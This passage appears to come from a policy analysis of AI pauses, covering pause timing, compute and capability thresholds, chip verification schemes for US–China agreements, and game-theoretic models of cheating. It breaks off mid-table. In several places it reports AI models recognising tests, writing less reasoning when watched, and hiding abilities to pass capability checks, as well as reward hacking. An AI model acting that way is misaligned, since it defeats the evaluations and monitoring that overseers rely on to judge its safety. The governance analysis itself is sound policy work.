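Part of this disagreement is about how low the risk has to go. Someone willing to accept an 18% risk needs a much shorter pause than someone who insists on 3%, even if they agree about everything else.

Waiting also has a downside, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure much of what kills them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates the delay that would maximise the life expectancy of people alive today. It is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. A short delay is best when safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and often when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. However, he leaves future generations out of the calculation, and they have the most to lose from extinction.

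Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight. He assumes that an individual has a 0.75% chance of dying each year, and that civilisation has a 0.1% chance each year of an existential catastrophe from causes other than misalignment. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both risks, the reduction in misalignment risk needed to justify another year of delay would be somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects a year of delay to achieve that easily for the first few years, though perhaps not for decades.

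Even in the last column of the table, the risk falls by two or three points a year, which is well above Carlsmith's threshold. This partly answers people who say that a few years would change little if alignment is very hard, although they are right that the danger would remain. A pause can be worth having even if it is far too short, but not if research makes no progress at all. Carlsmith criticises advocates who ignore this condition. He says some of them would keep restrictions in place until there is something like a formal proof of safety, however little each further year achieves.

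### How the time could be wasted

A company can pause and still learn too little about whether its model is safe. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI halted its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Safety testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of safety. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't establish whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

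Business Standard reports that OpenAI used the weeks of delay to strengthen its safeguards. But the company resumed without having determined whether the model was safe. Carlsmith would avoid this by making each advance conditional on meeting a safety standard, so that a pause ends when the evidence is good enough rather than on a preset date.

Companies might also spend the extra time on other work. In the simplest pause that the AI Futures Project considers, they would use all their compute to serve customers. Under Gan's assumptions, a year of this at the start of takeoff would leave the risk at about 57% instead of 40%. The risk would be even higher without his assumption that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute. Reserving compute for safety is harder to enforce, because much research improves both safety and capabilities. The AI Futures Project suggests making companies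 publish what they do with the reserved compute. A company that used it for capability research would then be paying for discoveries that its competitors could copy.

Some measures that sound like long delays also gain very little time. Lifland estimates that postponing one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He expects more from a rule that companies must wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successors. If the rule applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, which is useful but far less than a year or two.

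Safety research may need the more capable models that a pause withholds. Amodei held a version of this view in 2023, and it could apply again if the methods that work on today's models fail on stronger ones. Gan tests a case in which half of all safety knowledge becomes obsolete over the takeoff. A 12-month pause that moves capability research compute into safety then lowers the risk by about 44 percentage points, compared with 60 if nothing becomes obsolete. The pause still helps a lot in that case, but a greater loss of knowledge would reduce the benefit further. Researchers can also keep learning during a pause, because it need not stop them from experimenting on existing models or watching how people use them.

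### Pausing now or when AI can do the research

The alternative is to let capabilities advance until AI systems can do much of the safety research, then pause. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The AI Futures Project agrees that extra time is worth more late in the takeoff, because going too fast is riskier then and smarter AI systems can help with both alignment and governance.

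Extra time could allow much more safety research. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems able to do most of this research would normally exist for three months before much more powerful ones replaced them, and that companies would devote 7% of their efforts to safety during those months. Stretching the period to two years and raising the share to 70% would produce 80 times as much safety work. The extra work might include experiments that nobody could finish in three months, though the total would not be 80 times as useful.

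An early pause might also use up the political will for a later one. Voters who accept a year of restrictions and see no disaster may conclude that the warnings were exaggerated, and Carlsmith worries that a poorly timed effort could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by the blogger felipecalerof, argues that stopping too soon freezes research when it has little leverage and keeps people from learning when the critical period will be. It may even leave less time in that period, for instance because of stored-up compute and algorithms, the "dry tinder" described in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. felipecalerof prefers limits that governments can tighten or loosen as they learn more, such as a cap on capabilities that rises at an adjustable rate.

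The will to act may not get used up in this way. A modest early restriction could give companies and regulators practice, which is one reason Lifland welcomes Anthropic's decision to try a 14-day wait before using new models for AI research. Doing nothing can provoke a backlash too. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, favours some preparation now partly because it fears that a public angered by AI's disruptions would demand poorly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

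Delaying a pause also has a technical downside. By the time AI systems are good enough to take over safety research, they may also be good enough to sabotage it, and the state hazard (the ongoing risk from keeping them running) will be higher. In Gan's main scenario, a one-month pause at the start of the 18-month takeoff, with the usual amount of safety research, reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117. The benefit shrinks as the takeoff proceeds, and from month 15.9 an extra month of pausing increases the hazard. By then the current model is already dangerous, and little of the total hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

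Gan also looks for conditions that would favour waiting. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff, the best time to start a 12-month pause is still the very beginning. If half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete instead, the best start moves to month 2.1, but waiting until then brings almost no gain. A long wait helps only if both happen. The best start is then month 9.2, and the pause lowers the risk by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate start.

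On these figures, starting too early reduces the benefit by about three points, while starting too late can eliminate nearly all of it. A late pause can also be hard to time. In the case that favours waiting, with a ceiling of 0.15 a month, a 12-month pause keeps the hazard below the ceiling only if it begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. Governments would have to recognise this window of about ten weeks as it happened.

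But Gan's earliest pause begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. The model does not cover earlier pauses, when AI systems would be less useful as safety researchers. The case for stopping now rests more on diplomacy. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a long international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the American lead allowed. His plan could still provide the valuable later months if the early pause leads to an agreement that lasts until AI can do much of the safety research.

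## What would have to be controlled, and could cheating be detected?

Developers improve AI with more compute, better algorithms and better data. An agreement to slow them down has to limit at least one of these inputs in a way that rivals can check. Compute is the easiest to limit because it requires chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) counts only a handful of companies that manufacture the most advanced chips, among them TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC. The designers of those chips depend on specialised software from a few firms such as Synopsys and Cadence.

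Algorithms are much harder to control, since a researcher can memorize one and take it elsewhere. Governments could watch the researchers instead. Scher thinks thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, which is few enough to keep track of. Tracking every software engineer would mean tracking tens of millions of people.

For several years, chips were also a good guide to what AI would soon be able to do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could track companies' chips and energy use to see which ones were scaling up. "Scaling laws", which relate the size of a training run to the resulting model's performance, gave a rough forecast of each advance. That link has since weakened, which matters a great deal for the two most detailed designs for an agreement.

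### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 (Scher and colleagues) would stop AI from advancing much beyond its current abilities. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations in total, and require official approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ban is strict even by 2025 standards, because the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models.

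The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, roughly 40% of its top speed, 16 would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. So the owner of a cluster this size could break the approval rule within three weeks without anyone noticing, but could not get far towards training a frontier model.

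To enforce the chip limit, governments would first have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies and police to trace existing chips through supply chain records, mandatory reports, electricity use and whistleblowers. Monitoring of new chips would begin at the factory. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the monitored facilities. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later replace some visits. They would also let inspectors tell safe uses from forbidden ones, so owners could use the chips for more purposes.

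These limits would gradually become less effective if algorithms kept improving, since developers could do more with the same 10²⁴ operations. The draft therefore restricts research that leads towards superintelligence. It also restricts research that would make cheating easier, such as methods for training one model on chips scattered across many sites.

The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that could adjust the thresholds as circumstances changed. The coalition would first restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that refused to join. Sanctions and visa bans could follow, and members would disrupt a superintelligence project if nothing else stopped it. Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all of this at once, so they include a version that builds from current policy to the full agreement in stages. They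 believe the full agreement would have been technically sufficient to hold back superintelligence if states had adopted it in 2025, but warn that better AI or new ways of developing it could make the agreement less effective.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, allows AI to keep improving under supervision. It shares a name and a similar aim with Greenblatt's Plan A but is far more detailed. Under the plan, the United States and China jointly control the supply of AI chips, trace existing chips, and allow inspections of the data centres that hold them. Developers may train models only up to a capability ceiling, which the parties raise over time. Progress almost stops around 2035, when AI matches top human experts at nearly every task. In 2040, people hand over control to AI systems they trust. The project thinks superintelligence would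 otherwise have arrived in 2030.

The plan still lets compute production quadruple every year, and by 2032 the American allowance is 5 billion H100-equivalents. To deter cheating, each superpower keeps the ability to disable the other's data centres if the deal breaks down.

The two designs differ most sharply over research. MIRI would restrict it, while Plan A would make companies publish their algorithms. The AI Futures Project argues that companies race to find better algorithms because secret ones are their main advantage over competitors, so compulsory sharing would remove much of the incentive. Sharing would also help other companies and countries catch up, making it less likely that one of them would dominate. But anyone who had hidden enough chips could then use the world's best algorithms without having to discover them.

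| | MIRI draft | AI 2040: Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A halt, potentially for decades | Slower progress, with a handover to AI in 2040 |
| Main limit | No training run above 10²⁴ operations | A capability ceiling that rises over time |
| Chips | No more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | Joint control of supply, inspected data centres and a cap on growth |
| Algorithms | Restrictions on research | Compulsory publication |
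| Response to cheating | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Each side can disable the other's data centres |
| Hardest thing to detect | Secret research | Hidden chips |

Plan A therefore relies heavily on finding almost every chip. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, but nobody has tried this. Even if the estimate is right, 15,000 of every million chips would be unaccounted for, which is enough to matter. They would be most dangerous if a government already had them in one place, and much less dangerous if they were spread among thousands of small owners.

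### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to track advanced chips, which all pass through a narrow supply chain, rather than rely on searching for secret data centres. A covert data centre may be hard to spot, and a cheat may not need a large one, because several smaller sites can increasingly train a model together over a network.

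The simplest method is to send inspectors. Owners declare their chips, and the inspectors count them and install cameras that would show if any left the building. Governments could start immediately if they were willing to let foreign inspectors in.

A chip could also report its own location. Servers at known places around the world would send it messages and time the replies. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer.

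Each chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key to prove its identity. Anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer in the chip's place, so the method needs chips that are better protected against tampering. The method's advantage is that inspectors would not have to enter the building and might learn only roughly where the chip is.

### Checking what the chips are doing

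A chip that inspectors know about can still take part in a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each data centre keep a record of its chips' work and show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

The MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations could be hard to verify. At the speed assumed earlier, a run of that size takes about 690,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s supplies 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of them to rule out a forbidden run. If a country had ten such data centres and could combine their spare chip-hours, inspectors would have to account for more than 99%. A limit of 10²⁶ would be far easier to check, because all ten data centres together would need almost a month of uninterrupted work to reach it.

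Inspectors could check the records by rerunning a sample of the declared jobs and comparing the results. But the jobs may contain trade or military secrets, so both governments would need a data centre that they trusted not to leak. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Inspectors could also try to infer what a chip is doing from its power consumption, though a well-resourced state could probably disguise the chip's work.

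A more promising method is to restrict the connections between chips. Chips training a model together exchange large amounts of data, whereas chips answering users' questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate freely but allow very little data in or out of the group. The group could still serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the wiring but not to anybody's code, and existing technology would need only minor changes.

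Changes in training could make the method less effective. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and developers reward the attempts that succeed. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, which looks similar to serving customers. Scher and Thiergart focused on pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, but foresaw that agreements might eventually need to cover the later stages too.

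Another option is to place a secure processor beside each AI chip. This processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the declared job, or block connections to other chips. Its casing would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Plan A's capability ceiling requires inspectors to test models as well. They would have to confirm that the model they tested was the one the developer used, without either side learning the other's secrets. Some Nvidia chips can already run approved code in a sealed environment, although perhaps not securely enough to keep out a determined state. Even if inspectors had the right model, it could recognise the test, as OpenAI's Astra often did, and pass by hiding abilities that exceeded the ceiling.

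### Watching the research

The MIRI draft is most vulnerable to cheating on research. Scher cites a finding by his MIRI colleague Peter Barnett that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than eight H100s to develop, and eight is half the number the draft would let anyone own without monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small.

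But many ideas that do well at a small scale fail at a large one, and some of the most valuable produce large gains only in big training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in a run of 10²⁵. A secret team with eight chips might test that technique and discard it. To find out what works at the frontier, it would need more chips, which would make the team easier to catch.

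Scher lists 28 ways to discourage or detect forbidden research, and many of the most useful involve people more than machines. Whistleblowers come first among his methods against secret projects. The American financial regulator gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could copy this scheme and add asylum for informants and their families. Inspectors could also question researchers and search buildings at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand such a search in any member country, but none has ever done so.

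Known AI companies would face closer supervision. Auditors could work inside them full time, as government inspectors have done at American nuclear power plants since 1978. AI systems could read the companies' code and report only apparent violations, which would protect other secrets. Several employees from different divisions could be required to sign regular statements that no banned work was under way, so more people would have to lie to hide it. Unexplained improvements in a company's models would also give inspectors reason to look more closely.

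Many people would stop because the work had become illegal. Scher guesses that a credible ban would reduce frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The effect would be strongest on companies and academics. A government that wanted to cheat could promise its researchers immunity, money and secrecy, so the threat of prison would do little to stop the most dangerous kind of project.

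Once AI systems do most AI research, a secret project needs fewer people who might reveal it, and it can run as many AI researchers as its chips allow. But inspectors could monitor AI workers more intrusively than human ones, since this raises fewer legal and moral objections.

How much of this could governments use today? The table combines the judgements of Scher and Thiergart with those in Scher's later paper.

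| What inspectors need to know | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Visits, counts and cameras | Usable now, given access |
| | Location signals from the chips | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Whether chips are training a large model | Restricted connections between groups of chips | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| | Secure processors beside the chips | Under two years to design and test one version |
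| | Running sampled jobs again | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Whether a tested model is the one in use | Sealed environments on chips | Basic versions close in 2024, perhaps not secure against a state |
| Whether anyone is doing banned research | Whistleblowers, interviews and resident auditors | Precedents in other fields |
| | AI review of code | Needs adapting from tools that look for bugs |

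Scher and Thiergart said in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research and development. They still thought verification was likely to be feasible even if governments needed it very soon, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Relying on physical access makes an early agreement harder to negotiate, because each government has to let a rival's inspectors into its most valuable data centres until better tools exist.

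### What the 2026 evidence does to compute limits

Compute limits work only if dangerous models need a lot of compute. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, in many cases considerably fewer. These models included some that had advanced the frontier.

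The number matters because 10²⁶ was already a regulatory threshold, which Anthropic supported as a starting point when it backed SB 53, a Californian AI safety law. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, now says that a 10²⁶ threshold can miss highly capable models, and that relying on it alone left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports his remarks in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026). Since June, the company has recommended 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects AI to speed up the search for more. It suits Anthropic to say it trains models more efficiently than its rivals, but a lower threshold would also bring more of its own models under regulation.

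Other evidence supports this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason and guessed that help from AI caused much of the change. The estimate may not apply to messier work, which is harder to grade.

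backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, argues that Anthropic's disclosure is really bad news for Plan A. The plan can safely publish algorithms only if every cluster large enough to exploit them is under inspection. The arithmetic supports the worry. The 15,000 chips missing from every million would, if someone ran them together, perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over six months. If a frontier model took a tenth as much, they could train one in less than three weeks. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more than 10²⁶. Developers also need compute for failed experiments and for running the finished model, so the training run alone understates what a secret project would require.

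The MIRI draft holds up better. Its limit of 10²⁴ is a hundred times lower than the figure Anthropic disclosed, and it does not rely on compute limits alone. The draft would also make it illegal to test new algorithms at the scale where the most valuable ones show their value. Davidson thinks that scale-dependent algorithms will hardly slow progress at companies that are free to make large runs. An agreement that banned such runs could slow progress much more. But a lower threshold means that inspectors have to monitor more chips and more ordinary businesses, and every gain in efficiency puts pressure on governments to lower it again.

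### Would it be better to limit capability?

If compute is a poor guide to what models can do, regulators could try to limit capability directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one way to do this in November 2026. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends judging models by how well they predict text that was not in their training data.

Suppose a text contains *N* tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gave the token in position *i* a probability *pᵢ* before seeing it. The model's log-perplexity, also called its pretraining loss, is

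−(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p_N*)

Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI measures its models on its private code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began solving important open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model. Small changes in the score have accompanied very large changes in what the models can do.

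Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when scores reach 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. A week later, OpenAI said in *People must remain in control of the future* that it would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and that the test for passing the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor the models.

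Such a limit would account for gains in algorithmic efficiency, which compute limits miss. A developer that found a much more efficient algorithm would reach the agreed score with fewer chips, but would still have to stop there.

It might have to stop soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times faster. Going from 0.76 to Pachocki's window would take five or six months at the new rate, compared with about three years at the old one.

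The sevenfold acceleration may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years and may have fixed the problem, then applied two years of research at once and used the compute it had built up. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to automation. This explanation makes a permanent acceleration of that size less likely, but a company that can save up improvements and release them together could also reach a limit with little warning.

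The bigger problem is that perplexity doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan compared OpenAI's scores with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. IT之家 gives the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* (2026).

| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
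| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. The three OpenAI models that share almost the same log-perplexity differ mainly because of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, although OpenAI released it almost three years later. Someone watching only this number would have missed most of the progress in between. Mowshowitz still considers it useful to track.

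A limit on pretraining could also push developers towards riskier training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays Anthropic's concern that companies would try to get more out of reinforcement learning and use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase a high score instead of doing what its developers want. In Anthropic's automated tests, its models with more pretraining also showed less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If that pattern is real, a limit on pretraining would restrict the safer part of the process. But the larger models are also better at recognising tests, so they may behave better only when they think someone is checking.

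Comparisons between companies would be difficult too. Developers divide text into tokens in different ways and train on different data, both of which change the score. Measuring the loss per character would correct for the tokens but not for the data. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-2 and GPT-3 are worse at predicting code than their general ability would suggest, because of their training data. A developer could therefore cheat by leaving out material similar to the test until pretraining was over, staying within the limit, and then teaching the model the missing skills. The lowest possible score is also unknown. As models approach it, each small improvement in score may bring a larger gain in ability, so equally spaced limits would become less and less cautious.

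The proposal also does not specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

Kaplan prefers a combination of measures. He would test finished models on capability benchmarks, check directly whether they can evade monitoring, and track how much AI is speeding up research. He would also place outside auditors inside companies, and make companies wait before using a new model to build its successor. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to turn into a number that rival states will accept. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, reports that the abilities most relevant to automated research are getting harder to measure.

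Outsiders also need a company's cooperation to measure any of this. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic offers to publish how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates its compute. Evaluators from several organisations would work inside the company to check the figures. Anthropic has already let METR examine internal data over about 11 weeks. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers cannot check them.

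An American company that will not let a friendly American nonprofit publish that evidence is unlikely to show it to Chinese inspectors. This is a strong reason for a treaty to keep a compute limit, even though compute is an increasingly poor measure of danger. Inspectors can count chips and check their connections without learning how a company trains its models. The treaty could then use capability tests to determine what developers may do with declared chips, while the compute limit, set well below 10²⁶, would restrict what anyone could do in secret.

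## How soon must an agreement start, and how long could it hold?

An agreement is fast enough if it takes effect before anyone builds the AI it would forbid. Call the time left before dangerous AI *T*. "Dangerous" here means the start of takeoff, because events may then move faster than diplomats can. Governments have to negotiate a deal (*N*), get verification equipment ready (*V*) and bring the world's chips under inspection (*I*). If they take these steps one after another, they are in time only if

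*T* > *N* + *V* + *I*

The best-studied of these is *V*. *Introducing Plan A* says the plan's monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), says that inspectors could verify rules for data centres "within a few years if serious efforts are made". Both estimates may be optimistic. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the Plan A team's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

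### One deal, two deadlines

Suppose the United States and China begin talks in January 2027 and reach a deal within a year. Engineers then spend 18 months on the verification equipment, and inspectors need another year to install it and account for the chips. The agreement takes effect in July 2030, 42 months after talks began. That is six months in time to prevent a takeoff that would otherwise begin at the end of 2030, but 18 months too late for one that begins at the end of 2028.

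The earlier date is Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for when AI research will be fully automated, which he gave in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. At this pace, the talks would have had to begin in July 2025 to meet that date.

Governments could save time by having engineers develop the equipment while diplomats talk. Only the slower task would then add to the total, which would fall to 30 months. That is still six months too late for Kokotajlo's date. IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures in advance, which would shorten *V* before anyone had agreed to a slowdown. But the dialogue is at an early stage. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported in September that the two governments had said they would resume official talks after a two-year halt.

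Countries could save more time by freezing development first and negotiating the details afterwards. In Plan A, as described in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, they declare their chips and stop all new training runs, and only then start the long negotiation over permanent rules. During the freeze, inspectors would only have to confirm that data centres were serving customers and not training models. If negotiations over the freeze began in January 2027, leaders took six months to agree, and inspectors took nine more to reach the large data centres, the freeze would be in force by April 2028. Both durations are guesses, and freezing first depends on rivals admitting each other's inspectors before much of the equipment that would protect their secrets exists.

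### How far away is the deadline?

Most people who build AI expect it to become extremely capable soon. In surveys Anthropic published in October 2026 as *The AI expectations gap*, 91% of its staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Mowshowitz says in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that the leading laboratories also think superintelligence will probably come soon.

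Outside forecasters gave much later dates for a different milestone. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) said 2047. The institute published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. If 2047 were the deadline, diplomats could begin the 42-month programme as late as mid-2043.

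The two groups disagree less than these dates suggest. AI could make a great discovery, or automate AI research, years before it was better than the best lawyers, teachers and accountants at everything they do. The panel also answered before OpenAI published the figures showing that its pretraining had sped up since February. But some of the disagreement is real. Mowshowitz quotes the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who finds Plan A so implausible that he hardly knows where to start, because he doubts that superintelligence would bring anything close to unlimited power. Mowshowitz thinks Lee is wrong, but agrees that anyone who does not expect superintelligence soon should oppose a deal like Plan A.

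Planning for the average date would be a mistake. Someone who gives a 20% chance to the end of 2028 and an 80% chance to 2047 has an average in the 2040s. A deal ready at the start of 2035 would be six years late in the first case and 12 years early in the second. Preparing verification equipment makes sense in both cases, because its cost is small compared with the damage from being late. Kokotajlo's team estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars. Starting the halt itself early is harder to justify, since it costs far more and may not last until the world needs it.

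### Why a pause gets harder to keep

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds a rival country to the takeoff model and asks how long the two countries could maintain a pause. That depends on how much time each would have to respond if the other cheated.

In the main example, the follower is six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and at first provides 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by itself. If its own research ran at a constant speed, catching up would take

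ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

months, where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. Gan's inputs make *u* about 4.4, which gives 16 months. The follower's research also speeds up as its compute grows and its models improve, so the full model gives 12 months. Gan fitted the model to produce that number, which comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement. The useful point is that a lead of six months can buy a pause of about a year.

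Now suppose both countries pause. The gap between them stays the same, but they keep installing chips, and compute still doubles every six months. Four times the compute makes research twice as fast, so after two years the follower has 16 times as many chips and could do research four times as fast as on the first day. If it cheats then, it needs only 5.7 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, when catching up takes 8.6 months.

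### When cheating pays

Gan then gives each country a payoff for every outcome. Each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country secretly advances without being caught, it gets 3.2 and the country that kept its word gets 0.6. If inspectors expose the cheating in time, the other country restarts its programme and both get 1.0.

Let *p* be the chance of exposure in time. Cheating is then worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, and keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, so cheating is the better choice only when *p* is below about 32%. Inspectors can therefore deter cheating without being nearly certain of catching it. But as the catch-up time shrinks, they need closer monitoring to keep the chance of exposure at even 32%, and both countries pay for it.

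| Months into the pause | Time a cheat needs to catch up | Value of the agreement to each country after monitoring costs (racing = 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the agreement is worth no more than a race. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would want to pay for it.

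The date depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8 of a planned 36, by which time a cheat could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart. If the cost doubles, the agreement never begins. Cooperation lasts only until month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its programme after learning of a breach, or if compute doubles every three months instead of every six. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months, so there is no agreement at the original monitoring cost, which is a worrying result for anyone hoping for a deal between near equals. A verified promise that both countries will do the same amount of safety research makes the agreement more valuable and extends it to month 25.5.

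The figure of 18.9 months is not a forecast, since Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost and says that no evidence guides some of those choices. The direction of the result is more believable than the date. The result also depends on what a follower gains by cheating. In Gan's example, a follower could cheat from the first day while the leader paused for all 36 months, and the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, at month 39.6. So cheating benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps for military use.

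Even successful deterrence leaves considerable danger. At the 32% threshold, a government that cheats anyway has a 68% chance of escaping detection. Reducing that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring from the first day, which is more than three times what either country would accept.

The threat to restart may also not be credible. The payoffs above assume milder risks than Gan's own simulations, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, a country that discovered a breach would rather stay paused than join the race, and its rival would know this. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but the agreement is worth keeping only until month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from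 cooperating that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

### What a pause achieves if nobody cheats

Gan also simulates the probability of catastrophe when both countries keep their word.

| | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
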